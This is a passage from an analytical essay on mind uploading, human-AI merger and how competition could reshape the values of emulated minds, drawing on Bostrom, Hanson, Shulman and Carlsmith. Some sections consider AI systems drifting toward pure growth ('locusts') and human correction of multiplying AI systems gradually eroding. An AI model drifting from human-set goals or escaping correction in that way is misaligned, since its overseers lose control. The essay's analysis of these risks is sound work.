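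The defense of posthuman dignity also does not show that posthumans would care about living humans, which is what matters in a contest with machines. Even if Bostrom is right that an edited emulation deserves full respect, the emulation might care nothing for living humans and so be no ally to them. Bostrom allows for this danger in an extreme case, saying that anyone who creates a being powerful enough to take over the planet must make sure that it has humane inclinations. That obligation applies just as much to someone who plans to become such a being.

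### Values that need a body

William Stewart (2024) argues in *The human biological advantage over AI* that ethics depends on living tissue. In his account, people know that murder is wrong because they have felt pain and fear in their own bodies and can imagine the victim's. Love and fear involve the heart, lungs, skin and stomach, which a living nervous system connects to the mind. He thinks an AI without a living nervous system could be kind only by reasoning that it should be, and would stop as soon as a new calculation favored something else. He compares such an AI to a psychopath who imitates sympathy.

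Stewart is right that human emotion is physical, but his conclusion rests on the claim that nobody could ever simulate a nervous system, which he asserts but doesn't show. An emulation is an attempt to simulate one, and a good emulation would include the effects of hormones and a beating heart. People with paralyzed bodies still love and grieve, although all their hormones and some nerves still link body and brain. His argument is much stronger against the AI trained on writings, which has only descriptions of fear. It is also a reason to worry about emulations that run with a crude virtual body.

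Other values need a body because they are about bodily things. A computer could give an uploaded person the taste of bread and the company of friends at a virtual table, but nobody there would go hungry without the meal, so cooking for someone would lose part of what makes it an act of care. Two uploaded people could hold hands in a virtual room, but an uploaded grandmother would need a robot body to hug a grandson who had not been uploaded, and he might not want to be hugged by a robot.

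Birth may matter even more. A human child is born helpless, is unlike anyone else, and needs about 20 years of care. A society of uploaded people could copy a competent adult, who would start work the same day. People who have raised children often say that it taught them to put someone else first. If they are right, a population that grew by copying might keep the affections its members already had but form few new ones of that kind. Nobody has any evidence on this, because no such population has existed.

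Kass and his allies defend aging and death as well. The New Atlantis' *The Case for Enhancing People*, which argues against them, quotes Kass as calling the finitude of life "a blessing for every individual, whether he knows it or not", and the bioethicist Daniel Callahan as saying that conquering death would bring no known social good. They have a point about some virtues, such as courage. A firefighter who enters a burning building may lose everything, while an uploaded person with a fresh backup would risk only the few hours since it was made. But the uploaded person could still give up money, time or a friendship for someone else, and few people who have recovered from a deadly illness wish that medicine had let them die.

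Attachment to living nature would survive uploading, but self-interest would no longer support it. Anyone who breathes has a selfish reason to keep the air clean. An uploaded person might love forests as much as before, but she would no longer need them, so her wish to protect them would compete with her other wishes. A government of uploaded people could let the air become polluted without harming its voters.

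A faithful emulation would still want all these things, because her wants came from a body. If her virtual world supplied them badly, she would stay hungry after eating or miss the weather. Her makers could spend more on the virtual world or edit out the hunger. The edit would probably be cheaper, and she might beg for it. So a faithful emulation could end up edited because she was unhappy, even before any rival put pressure on her.

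### Endorsed growth or value drift

Someone who stops enjoying bread or wanting children may have lost something valuable, or may have outgrown it, as children outgrow a fear of the dark. A change in values is endorsed growth if the people who held the earlier values would have approved of it had they understood it, and value drift if they would not have. Many people who defended slavery might have come to condemn it if they had honestly considered the slaves' side, so their descendants' opposition counts as growth even though it would have angered them.

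Christiano mostly accepts the ordinary changes between human generations, and worries more about genetic engineering. There are good reasons to draw the line there, one being that parents and children live together for decades and can argue. Human biology also keeps culture within limits, so people a thousand years apart both want friends, food and the respect of others. Genetic engineering can move those limits, and the change may last, since the new biology wouldn't necessarily pull later generations back. But the line is not perfectly sharp, because human cultures with much the same genes have practiced human sacrifice and founded hospitals, so biology alone has never guaranteed values that most people today would accept.

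C. S. Lewis looked for the difference in how one generation treats the next. His book *The Abolition of Man*, which Carlsmith discusses, contrasts old birds teaching young ones to fly with a poultry-keeper who shapes birds for purposes they know nothing about. A Roman father who believes that dying for one's country is noble, and teaches his son this, passes on a standard he also accepts for himself. If he doesn't believe it but finds brave sons useful, he is treating his son as the poultry-keeper treats the birds. By this test, parents who edit an embryo for kindness because they think everyone should be kind are doing something better than a company that edits its emulated workers to enjoy overtime.

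Good motives don't remove Lewis's other worry. He expected that one generation would eventually gain the power to decide what all later generations want, which would mean "the rule of a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions". Carlsmith notes that a democratic decision would help less than one might hope, because even if everyone alive took part, they would be a tiny group compared with the people whose values they were choosing.

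This worry applies as much to preserving values as to changing them. The philosopher Regina Rini (2015) sees a case for giving future people a moral head start, but thinks the present generation should be extremely confident before it limits how their morality can develop. Generations already disagree on some questions, such as whether remixing digital media is theft. Forethought goes further and argues that if AI locked in something close to current values, the future would probably miss out on almost all of its potential value. An emulation that could never change her mind would fully satisfy the wants reading but would still be a bad guardian of the future.

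The speed of change also matters, because people can approve of each step without approving of the overall result. Suppose each step replaces 1 percent of what people care about, and the people at each step approve of the next. After 69 steps, half of the original concerns are gone, and the people who began the series might be horrified. This takes about 1,700 years if each step is a 25-year generation, but less than six years for an emulated person who accepts one edit a month. One remedy is to compare each proposed edit with the values at the start of the series as well as with last month's, though that would also block some real improvements.

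### When the wants themselves are edited

A liberal answer is to let people decide for themselves, and for bodily changes this resolves much of the question. A woman who accepts an artificial heart can judge afterwards, by the same values as before, whether she chose well. If her wants are edited, the edit also changes the values she judges it by. Emma, the emulation in Bradley and Saad's story, deeply holds the values that her company forced on her, so her approval afterwards shows only that the edits worked.

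Consent in advance is better evidence, especially if the person already wanted to be different. Someone who hates her craving for alcohol can ask for an edit that removes it, and she has the same opinion of the craving before and after. A worker might instead accept an edit that makes her content with half her pay because she would otherwise lose her job. She wanted to keep the job but never wanted to be content with less. A useful test is whether the person would choose the new desire if nobody rewarded her for having it. Many edits that people accepted to keep up with machines would fail this test.

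Kass thinks that even someone who sincerely chooses to drink or take a mood-brightening drug is not the agent of the change that follows. She authorizes it, but she doesn't work it out for herself, as she would if an argument or an experience had persuaded her. This seems too strict for the alcoholic, who may have tried to work it out for years, but it is more convincing for somebody who buys a new political conviction because her colleagues have it.

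Emulation would allow a safeguard that living people have never had. Before an edit, the uploaded person could make an unedited copy of herself. The copy could spend a month studying the edited version's letters and decisions, then say whether she still wanted the change. This would double the cost of running her for that month. The copy could also misjudge the change, since the edited version might be very persuasive or the copy might fail to understand an improvement. Afterwards there would be two people, and neither could simply be deleted.

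No such check is available for embryos. The philosopher Hans Jonas feared that designing descendants would put the living in bondage to the dead, and Bostrom replied that the descendants would have the technology to undo anything they disliked. His reply works for height or health, since a settler who resented her resistance to radiation could in principle have it reversed. But it fails for edits to what she wants, because if the edit made her content with her designers' choices, she would never ask to have it reversed.

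The choice reading gives consent the most weight, and it does not rule out a choice to stop caring about others. A million uploaded people could each agree, sincerely and without pressure, to an edit that made them indifferent to anyone still living in a body. Nothing would have gone wrong on the choice reading, even though the people still in bodies would have lost a million protectors.

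## Whether competition would reshape enhanced and uploaded people

Competition could make uploaded people indifferent to others even if none of them chose to be. If uploads who care less about others get more work done, and the owners of the computers prefer to run whoever gets the most done, uploads who care will become rarer. Cyborgs would face a milder version of this pressure whenever a machine could do part of their thinking better than they could.

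### Merging with AI to keep pace

The best-known case for joining with AI is Altman's *The Merge*, a 2017 essay that calls a merger "probably our best-case scenario". Altman reasons that two species will come into conflict if both want to dominate, so humans and AI should become one team whose members care about each other. Otherwise people may be a "biological bootloader", like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. He thinks the merger could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot, and that it had already begun with phones and social media.

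TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* reports that Altman was still writing in 2025 that "the merge happens slowly". In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wants tools that "augment and elevate people", not entities that replace them, which The Nation (2026) contrasts with the earlier essay. Ashlee Vance's *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine story about Neuralink's first patient, reports that Elon Musk also thinks humans and machines will become one.

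Early in 2024 the policy writer Dean Ball took up Altman's idea in *Humanity's Next Leap*. Ball thinks augmenting the brain is probably the only way for people to keep up with the inventions and complexity that AI will produce, though he admits nobody knows whether it would work. He suggests that headsets or earphones that read brain activity through the skull might be enough, without surgery. He expects people who merge with AI to outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so".

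So far, brain implants have restored lost abilities but have not extended normal ones. Constantin reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (2026) that the man with motor neuron disease who speaks through an implant has used it independently for two years with 99 percent accuracy, and works full time. The implant lets him do roughly what his colleagues can do without one.

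In *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Naomi Bashkansky (2026), who left OpenAI in July 2026 to join the start-up Conduit, imagines how a healthy person might use such a device in the near future. She pictures herself looking at a graph while wearing a headband and being confused by the labels. Software turns her confusion into an instruction, and an AI relabels the graph. She hopes AI will then feel like an extension of the user, and no longer like a coworker whom people desperately try to keep up with. But in her story the AI does nearly all the work. It makes the graphs, writes the text and prepares the slides, while she shows what she wants through her confusion, annoyance and curiosity.

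Ball suggests that people could also contribute tacit knowledge, the things they know how to do but can't fully put into words. This would be valuable as long as AI lacked it. But a device that lets an AI use this knowledge can also record it. Developers can then train the next model on the recordings, so the more complete the merger is, the sooner the AI can do without the person.

Something like this has already happened in chess. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any combination of people and programs, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Programs have since become so strong that a human partner who overrules one usually picks a worse move.

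A human partner slows an AI down even if her judgment is good. Suppose the AI can do a job in one minute and she needs ten minutes to check it. Together they take 11 minutes per job, so the AI alone is 11 times as fast. If an implant halves her checking time, the AI alone is still six times as fast, so her judgment has to make each job six times as valuable to be worth the wait. It may do that for a decision to start a war, but this is unlikely for most work.

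Ball's reasoning about people who refuse to merge therefore also applies to people who do. If they win because a machine does more of their thinking, an AI with no human part should beat them. Altman's team also can't stop someone else from building an AI with no humans on its side. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. When several AIs bid for people as partners, people can get a larger share of the gains, but the value of their cooperation still falls to zero once the AIs stop depending on them.

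Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* claims that even the outcome Altman hopes for would mean the complete disappearance of humanity. That is too strong for a headset that sends instructions, but it fits a merger meant to keep pace with machines. Any thinking the person still does herself would hold back the pair of person and machine, so she would have to hand over more and more of it. If she ends up only saying what she wants, she could have done that without merging, as the parents in Carlsmith's example do when they instruct the guard. A better link to her brain would still make her instructions clearer.

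### A world run on a thousand people

The economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) gives the most detailed account of how competition might affect uploaded people, whom he calls ems. He assumes that emulations are cheap, that their owners can copy them and run them at different speeds, and that engineers can adjust a brain slightly but not redesign it. He also assumes that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human level when emulations arrive. AI has since moved far ahead of emulation, so the book describes how uploaded people would fare without the AI rivals they would probably face.

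Wages would still fall very low. Hanson explained to Gizmodo that the wage for a job would settle near the sum of three costs:

*w* = *c* + *T*/*n* + *e*

Here *c* is the cost of running one emulation, *T* the cost of training someone for the job, *n* the number of copies made after the training, and *e* whatever extra payment it takes to get a second productive person to compete for the work. Suppose training costs $1 million and a career lasts 40,000 hours. Training then adds $25 to the cost of each hour for a single worker, but only a small fraction of a cent when the cost is spread over a million copies. Minimum-wage laws could keep pay higher, but employers could then move the work to places without such laws.

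Hanson expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of the hardware and its upkeep by the time 1,000 people have been candidates for copying and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments. He calls all the copies of one person a clan, and expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Each might have billions or even trillions of members, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. Members would be as exceptional as Olympic champions are now, would tend to be hardworking, religious, married and good at getting up early, and might work 12 hours a day. Short-lived copies that start fresh in the morning and end or retire by evening would do most of the work, which Hanson thinks would cut costs by a factor of two or three.

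Selecting which people to copy would change the population's values even if nobody edited anyone. A thousand originals would be about one in eight million people alive today, and employers would choose them for their output. Bryan Caplan, an economist who reviewed the book for Econlib (2016), asks why employers wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with almost no personal life. If they did, Hanson's comparisons with ordinary people would mostly fail. Caplan finds this reassuring in one respect, because such docile workers would threaten no one.

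Caplan also doubts that life would be as comfortable for the workers as Hanson says. Hanson argues that employers would rarely use pain, since they rarely use it in skilled jobs today. Caplan replies that today's workers would quit if employers hurt them, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit, worked hard because they feared execution. Hanson's better argument is that slavery would bring little profit when free workers earn barely more than their upkeep.

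### How fast a small advantage spreads

Edits would add to the effect of choosing the originals. Suppose one uploaded person in a thousand has an edit that makes her slightly more productive, so employers make 101 copies of people like her for every 100 of anyone else. If she works 12 hours a day, the edit would only need to make her spend about seven more minutes a day working instead of talking with a friend.

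The ratio of edited to unedited people starts at 1 to 999 and grows by 1 percent with each round of copying. The two groups are equal after *n* rounds, when 1.01^*n* = 999, or

*n* = ln(999) / ln(1.01)

This is about 690 rounds, or 13 years at one round a week. After another 13 years, only about one person in a thousand would lack the edit.

| Advantage per round | Rounds to reach half the population | At one round a week | At one round per 25-year generation |
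|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 6,900 | 132 years | about 170,000 years |
| 1% | about 690 | 13 years | about 17,000 years |
| 10% | about 72 | 1.4 years | about 1,800 years |

Living humans are under selection too, but they reproduce so slowly that culture and law change long before a small inherited advantage can spread. Copying uploaded people removes that protection because it is much faster than reproduction. The calculation assumes that the advantage stays the same and that nobody intervenes. It also leaves out people who accept the edit because they expect it to become common, and they would make it spread faster.

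Randal Koene, a leading advocate of uploading, expected competition to reshape even what beings find rewarding. *Embracing competitive developments* (Koene, 2011) argues that a thinking being's success depends above all on a consistent system of rewards directed at survival. Koene expects some beings to learn to alter their own rewards and sees evidence that humans have already begun. He offers this as a reason to upload, but anyone who wants to preserve human-centered values could take it as a warning.

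*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people should not expect AI to want to dominate them. Natural selection made living things selfish, whereas developers select AI for being useful to its users, which makes it more likely to flatter them than to fight them. If this is right, it gives reason to worry about uploaded people, who would keep their inherited tendency toward rivalry. The argument also holds only while usefulness to humans decides which systems spread. Minds that copied themselves and paid for their own computers would face something much closer to natural selection.

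### Minds that drop whatever does not pay

In the first of two scenarios in *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes how competition among uploaded people could remove what makes their lives worth living. They begin to rent abilities instead of keeping their own. A person who can buy time on an excellent arithmetic module has no reason to run one herself, and she can do the same with language and eventually with decisions about her own life. People who rent these abilities gradually outcompete those who keep doing their own thinking. The result could be a rich and technically brilliant society with no conscious beings. Bostrom does not object to machines replacing living bodies, but he thinks a world without consciousness would have nobody to benefit from its wealth.

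In his second scenario, the workers are still conscious, but they do only repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Humor, music, games and friendship disappear because they no longer help anyone compete.

Bostrom takes this seriously because human tastes don't maximize reproduction under present conditions. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank he could, yet few men want to. People can ignore reproductive success because humans breed slowly, which has let the economy grow faster than the population for two centuries. Uploaded people could double their numbers in days. If they did so freely, average income would fall to the minimum needed to run a mind, and any taste that cost money would become a handicap.

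Play and art might survive competition as ways of showing off, though Bostrom doubts that this would preserve much of them. A peacock's extravagant tail is a sign of health because only healthy birds can grow one, and people may write poetry or throw parties partly for similar reasons. But many of these displays attract mates, which uploaded people wouldn't need because they would reproduce by copying. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly could also provide evidence of its qualities using fewer resources than it takes to write a poem. And many displays that require great effort or risk, such as gang violence, aren't worth preserving.

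Hanson expects far less to disappear. He thinks brains are too complicated to take apart, so competition might weaken people's interest in art, sex or parenting without removing any major human ability. Bostrom himself allows that bundles of abilities about the size of a human mind may turn out to be the most efficient. When a reader of Caplan's review suggested that engineers would simply remove self-awareness, Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain that could be cut out to do this while the rest kept working. The reader still had a fair point, because anyone able to run endless experiments on emulated brains would soon understand them much better than people do now. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest for the first years after emulation becomes possible.

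### Superorganisms

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favor groups of copies whose members willingly die for the group. He calls such a group a superorganism, by analogy with an ant colony. An employer could save an uploaded worker's state when she was rested and at her best, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete that copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this could multiply output several times for jobs that take less than an hour. A superorganism could also try different ways of training thousands of copies, keep the best one and delete the rest. People who cared about their own survival would resist being used like this.

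Workers' views about identity would affect how well they suited this life. Someone who agrees with Parfit might see deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening out, while someone who thinks each copy is a separate person would see it as death. The first view could spread because workers who held it would be cheaper to employ, whether or not it was true.

Shulman adds that when wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage lets one lineage outbid the others for computers. A country could ban the practice, but if economies were doubling every few weeks, a rival that allowed it might soon be able to disarm that country.

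War would also favor superorganisms. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first, though retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. Ordinary people on the attacking side would each face a 90 percent chance of death, while a superorganism could treat the loss as a larger version of the deletions it makes every day and replace its members later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a similar imbalance in blackmail, where better tools for making threats would mostly benefit reckless and callous groups.

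Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain in large groups. Cells in a body and members of a small team cooperate closely, but firms cooperate less, and nations even less. Copies that learn different jobs also become different people, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned. An employer who keeps returning to one saved worker therefore loses a lot of innovation. Contracts could provide most of the same gains, because a person can agree before copying how long each copy will run and what it will own.

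This is a good reason to doubt that one superorganism would take over the world. It is a weaker reason to expect ordinary attitudes to life and death to survive, since Hanson agrees that there would be some selection for people who peacefully accept such contracts.

### Faithful or competitive

Hanson and Shulman mostly imagine uploaded people competing with one another. A faithful emulation needs far too many chips to compete with AI, around 20,000 compared with 8 to 16 for a large AI model. An emulation edited enough to compete would no longer be faithful.

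Engineers would have to halve the emulation's computing needs more than ten times to get from 20,000 chips to 16. Better chips wouldn't close the gap by themselves, because the AI could use them too. Some savings would be harmless, such as more efficient code for the same calculations. But compressing a mind that far would discard most of what made it a copy of one particular person.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that human wages could eventually fall below what people need to live on, as land and energy become the main limits on growth. The same could happen to uploaded workers. If an AI can do a job with a thousandth of the hardware that a faithful emulation needs, the wage for that job will settle near the AI's costs, which is too little to pay for running the emulation. A few uploads might find work with customers who want advice from someone who has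 lived a human life, if such customers still exist and have money.

The AI researcher Anna Salamon, who worked on the question with Shulman, says in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* that emulation "is not a stable resting point", though it may help people build safe AI. The dilemma suggests this is because a society that creates faithful emulations to compete will be under pressure to edit them almost immediately.

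Critics say that becoming robust concedes the contest with machines. They are right if becoming robust means removing every trait that slows people down, because people would then give up what they were trying to defend.

### Letting AI do the competing

People don't have to be productive to survive or have influence. If AI can work for them, they need only be hard to kill and able to keep directing it. A landlord, for example, can live on rent without being good at any job. In Econlib, Caplan summarizes Hanson's economics as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". The economist Julian Simon expected living standards to keep rising, while Thomas Malthus expected population growth to hold them down. The robots would live on their wages, and people would live on the land, capital and robots they owned.

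An uploaded person could be an owner too. At $40,000 an hour, running her continuously would cost about $350 million a year. But a thousand uploaded people could take turns on the same computers for about $350,000 a year each. Each would be awake for less than nine hours a year and would leave the competing to AI the rest of the time. If each person's wealth then grew with an economy that doubled every year, they could all afford to be awake all the time after ten years, without ever having to work faster or care less about their friends.

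This avoids both the dilemma and the charge of conceding the contest. But it relies on an owner keeping her property and her AI for a very long time, and Hanson notes that people who live slowly are exposed to every upheaval in the faster society around them. Caplan supposes that each generation of fast-running emulations has only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing the property of biological humans. With about a hundred generations in a calendar year, the chance of a seizure within the year is around 40 percent. An uploaded owner who runs slowly would face much the same risk.

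Bostrom gives two further reasons why markets might not protect such people. First, their own values, or their successors', could change over time. Second, many people may want the future to include happy, playful minds, but each may leave it to others to support them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* finds the same problem among AIs. If several AIs care about people, each prefers that another help them, and in equilibrium an AI gives only if every AI that cares more has already given all it has.

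### Locusts

The owner's hardest opponent is Carlsmith's locust, which wants only to grow. The host of the ForeCast interview asked Carlsmith to imagine a peaceful society of gardeners beside an industrial swarm with the same goal as the locust. If the gardeners only garden, they lose. Sensible gardeners would have their AI build factories as fast as the swarm does, mark out some territory and garden there later.

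Carlsmith agrees that this would often work, but sees two ways it could fail. First, the fastest way to expand might destroy what the gardeners want to use. If burning most of a galaxy's resources brought a ship to the next galaxy 1 percent faster, the locusts would burn them, and the gardeners would not want to. Second, the most efficient methods might involve exploiting workers who can suffer. Two countries in an arms race can at least agree to stop, since neither wants to waste the money, but the locusts have no reason to make such an agreement. How much this matters depends on facts about space travel that nobody knows, including whether the first to reach a place can easily defend it.

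Carlsmith also thinks competition pushes other agents toward becoming locusts. Someone who wants money in order to feed people has to spend some of it on food. If she starts to want money for its own sake, she spends less and her fund grows faster. If she spends only a little of her capital on people each year, a much smaller rival who spends nothing may still need centuries to catch up. The same reasoning applies to the small share of resources needed to keep a planet livable. But an AI managing the fund might change during that time, and if the managers who spend least get more money to manage, any change will make it more like a locust.

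### Whether such a future would be bad

Hanson thinks the world he describes would be good by many ordinary standards. It would contain vast numbers of people who found their lives worth living, and productive people tend to be happy. Its residents would never need to be hungry, ill or in pain, and would spend their leisure in beautiful virtual places. Hanson asks readers to see this world as its residents would before disowning their descendants, because foragers would also have disliked much about farming societies, as farmers would about ours.

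Hard work and low wages need not mean misery. Hanson points out that most animals, and most humans before modern times, lived near subsistence. Caplan replies that no parent would be comforted to hear this about her own child. Uploaded workers' satisfaction is also weak evidence that their lives are good if employers chose and adjusted them partly for being satisfied.

Carlsmith offers reasons for hope even about a world of locusts. The locusts would have to be extremely intelligent to build spaceships and outwit one another, so they would understand the universe and keep learning. Consciousness might come with any mind that can reflect on itself, in which case competition couldn't remove it. Such a world might also be as varied as an ecosystem, and cooperation might still be an advantage, though kindness to the weak probably wouldn't be.

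He is not very comforted by this, and thinks unrestrained competition could be terrible. He told ForeCast that even if every sufficiently intelligent mind could discover what is good, selection would favor minds that cared less about acting on it. He also doesn't think people should trust competition just because it produced them. He imagines a small fish that creates a middle-sized fish, which then wonders whether to create a big one. The middle-sized fish can be glad that the process produced it and still want to stop before a bigger fish eats it.

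### Limits on copying and competition

Bostrom considers two ways to keep competition from removing what people value. One is to prevent dangerous kinds of minds from arising. Error-checking could make copies exact, but people also change by learning, and some people alive today would happily give up leisure to multiply. Preventing all such change would require a static society. He prefers the second way, changing the incentives, for example by taxing people who rent out their thinking and subsidizing those who keep human-like minds.

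Weak pressure in the right direction can be enough. In the copying example, suppose inspectors find a fraction *r* of the edited people in each round and persuade or compel them to reverse the edit. With an advantage of *s*, the edit stops spreading when

(1 + *s*) × (1 − *r*) ≤ 1

If *s* is 1 percent, inspectors need to find just under 1 percent of the edited people each round. A tax that reduced their copying by the same amount would work as well.

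The effort has to grow with the population, however. Inspectors who can check 10,000 people a week cover 1 percent of a population of one million but only half a percent of two million, and at that lower rate the edit spreads again. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds a similar problem in a model of people correcting AI systems. As the systems multiply, a limited supply of human correction has to cover more of them, and alignment established through human control can gradually erode. Selection may also work against the people who put effort into correcting the systems.

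The limits also have to come early. If governments took ten years to agree on them, an edit with a 1 percent weekly advantage would have spread from one person in a thousand to about 15 percent of the population, and those people would have an interest in blocking the agreement.

Bostrom also thinks one country could not do this alone, because countries that taxed nothing would outgrow it. Some countries would drop their protections in advance because they expected to lose. He concludes that if competition does lead somewhere terrible, only a singleton could prevent it. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, which could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a stable alliance.

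Shulman thinks superorganisms would make such an order easier to build. Countries that distrusted each other could send joint inspection teams, with each government supplying copies it trusted, and then return the inspectors to a saved state so that they took no secrets home. The same method could supply one loyal police officer for every other resident. Shulman says a government could use this power to uphold a liberal constitution or to create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Bostrom also warns that an oppressive singleton might last forever.

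Even a narrower agreement to limit copying would need strong surveillance, which Hanson thinks would be hard to manage. Ball similarly objects that hard limits on AI would require governments to be ready to use violence anywhere in the world to control software that costs nothing to copy. Carlsmith says that stopping every form of competition would take a kind of "fractal totalitarianism", with control at every level of society. But he thinks that might be unnecessary, since economies already forbid some ways of competing, such as violence, and allow others.

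People could also limit how they change themselves. An uploaded person could keep an unedited copy of herself to judge her edits. Bostrom suggests safety pacts that would also let the copy, or trusted friends, reverse those edits, but the pacts would not restrain rivals who refuse to make them.

Carlsmith's best hope for rivals is a bargain in which everyone gets a share of the future and agrees to stop growing at the others' expense. He now dislikes his own word "locust" because it makes some of the parties sound like pests, and he wants the bargain to include them wherever possible. He also opposes using the bargain to keep people in their present bodies or with their present morals, both of which he expects to change for the better. The bargain would have to hold while technology and the signatories kept changing, and he is not sure anyone could make a commitment that lasted that long.

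## People who stay biological, and protecting them as they are

Carlsmith's bargain would also have to cover people who never change. As long as anyone worth protecting still needs air, someone has to supply it and protect them from plagues, so becoming robust removes the disadvantage only if almost everyone does it.

If only some people upload, the cost of protecting biological humans falls by a smaller percentage than their number does. Part of the cost, such as keeping outdoor air breathable, is the same for one person as for eight billion. The rest, such as food and vaccines, grows with the number of people. If each part makes up half the total and 90 percent of humanity uploads, the cost falls by only 45 percent. A blackmailer would lose even less leverage, because 800 million people would still have biological bodies, and many would be the parents or children of people who had uploaded.

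### Who would change

The newest figures are for the mildest devices, which sense brain activity from outside the skull. EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices* (November 2026) reports that 39 percent of 500 American consumers were interested in using this technology to help with sleep, focus or mood. The survey is weak evidence because the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz ran it to gauge a possible market, but most respondents did not express interest even though the devices need no surgery.

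Uploading attracts fewer people. *Acceptance of cybernetic avatars for capability enhancement* (2026) reports a survey of 1,001 people, focused on Dubai, about avatars, robotic or virtual bodies that a person controls. About 42 percent approved of using one to change their appearance, including to a nonhuman form. For moving their consciousness into an avatar to become immortal, approval was 34.9 percent, the lowest for any enhancement in the survey. More than three quarters of participants were between 25 and 44, so the survey provides little evidence about older people.

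For *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?*, Brewer and Cuddy surveyed 1,015 American adults in February 2024. Support for developing mind uploading fell with age, although the old and the dying would have the least to lose by it. Average support was 1.72 on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support), slightly on the side of opposition. Respondents were more supportive of making other planets habitable, which averaged 2.28.

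Only one of these studies asked people whether they would upload themselves. Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, showed 128 people clips from a television series and a video game about two uploaded characters. Afterwards, 38 percent said they would upload if their body were dying. In a 2020 survey of 82 people who had not seen the clips, just over a quarter said they would and almost twice as many said they would not. The samples are small, and without a control group nobody can tell how much the clips changed people's minds.

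The participants' reasons had little to do with competition. When they ranked 13 attractions of uploading, being there for loved ones came first, with 165 points. Helping humanity survive came eighth, with 48, and better cognitive abilities tied for ninth, with 32. Their greatest worry was mental abuse or torture.

More people would consider a brain chip if they could turn it on and off. Six in ten said they would in a 2022 Pew Research Center poll of 10,260 American adults, which Vanian (2022) reports in *Most people say they're cool with having chips implanted in their brains*. In an earlier Pew survey about a chip that would greatly improve a healthy person's concentration, Americans were much more likely to express concern than enthusiasm.

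If 38 percent of all humans uploaded, about five billion would stay biological. The 38 percent figure is a high estimate, because the question was about people who were already dying.

### Eight billion emulations

Even if everyone agreed to be uploaded, there would not be enough computers. At about 20,000 H100 chips each, eight billion emulations would need 1.6 × 10^14 chips, or 1.6 million times the roughly 100 million forecast for the world in 2027. At 28 megawatts each, they would draw about 224,000 terawatts, which is some 11,000 times humanity's present energy use and more than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

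If the world spent a tenth of its annual output on running everyone as an emulation, it would have about $1,300 per person per year. Running one emulation continuously would now cost about $350 million a year, so the cost would have to fall roughly 270,000-fold, or halve 18 times. At the rate that supercomputer memory has grown, this would take about 40 years.

The cost of scanning would have to fall by an even larger factor. A full year of world output, divided equally, comes to about $13,000 per brain, so the price would have to fall more than a millionfold from Schons's figure of tens of billions of dollars. If AI made the economy 100 times as large, it could afford 100 times as much per person. Both targets would then be much easier to reach, but still far off.

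Even compressed to 15 chips each, eight billion emulations would take 120 billion chips, still 1,200 times the 2027 forecast.

Humanity also could not upload everyone in one round while people kept having children. About 130 million babies are born each year, and they would need air and food until they were old enough to decide whether to upload. *3. Uploading*, an essay on LessWrong, warns of a society in which being biological is "only for 'breeders'", who upload as quickly as they can. That society would still have to keep the planet livable or raise its children indoors.

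### Choosing when refusal is expensive

People who reject enhancement in a survey might accept it if refusing meant losing their income or safety. MacInnes and colleagues (2024), quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, argue that when states compete, "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it is good for people. A technology that looks beneficial can leave people worse off if it gives unequal societies an advantage over more equal ones, because the more equal ones must then copy them or lose. If implants made soldiers and engineers much better at their work, a country could require them even if most of its citizens disliked the idea.

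The same thing can happen inside a country without any order from the government. Suppose 10 people in an office of 100 want an implant for its own sake. The other 90 would rather nobody had one, but each will give in once enough colleagues have. One gives in when 10 colleagues have implants, another when 11 do, and so on up to 99. After the first 10 people get implants, the eleventh gives in, then the twelfth, until all 100 have one. If the eleventh person had waited for 11 colleagues instead of 10, the spread would have stopped at 10. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this mechanism in 1978, using a riot as his example. Surveys of who wants an implant are therefore a poor guide to how many people will get one, and counting implants afterwards would not reliably show how many people had wanted them.

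This kind of pressure would also defeat the condition that made implants acceptable to six in ten Americans, which was that people could turn them off. An employee may have a legal right to turn off her chip, but that right does little for her if she would lose her job for doing so.

The need to earn a wage may put less pressure on people to enhance themselves than this suggests. If an AI can do a job without human help, as seems likely for most work, an employer has no reason to demand implants. Danger would put harsher pressure on people. Someone who must upload or suffocate is not choosing freely, and a government that could have protected her but offered uploading instead has in effect threatened her.

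Societies sometimes compel people for the common good, by requiring vaccinations for school or drafting soldiers. But a vaccine leaves the patient the same person with the same body, while more than half of the philosophers in the PhilPapers survey accepted or leaned toward the view that uploading is death. Conscription is the closer comparison, and most countries limit it to emergencies and exempt conscientious objectors.

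People can choose freely whether to upload only if staying biological remains safe. This weakens the economic case for uploading, because a society that respects consent has to pay to protect biological people before it knows who will upload, and has to keep paying for everyone who declines.

### Votes for copies and claims on resources

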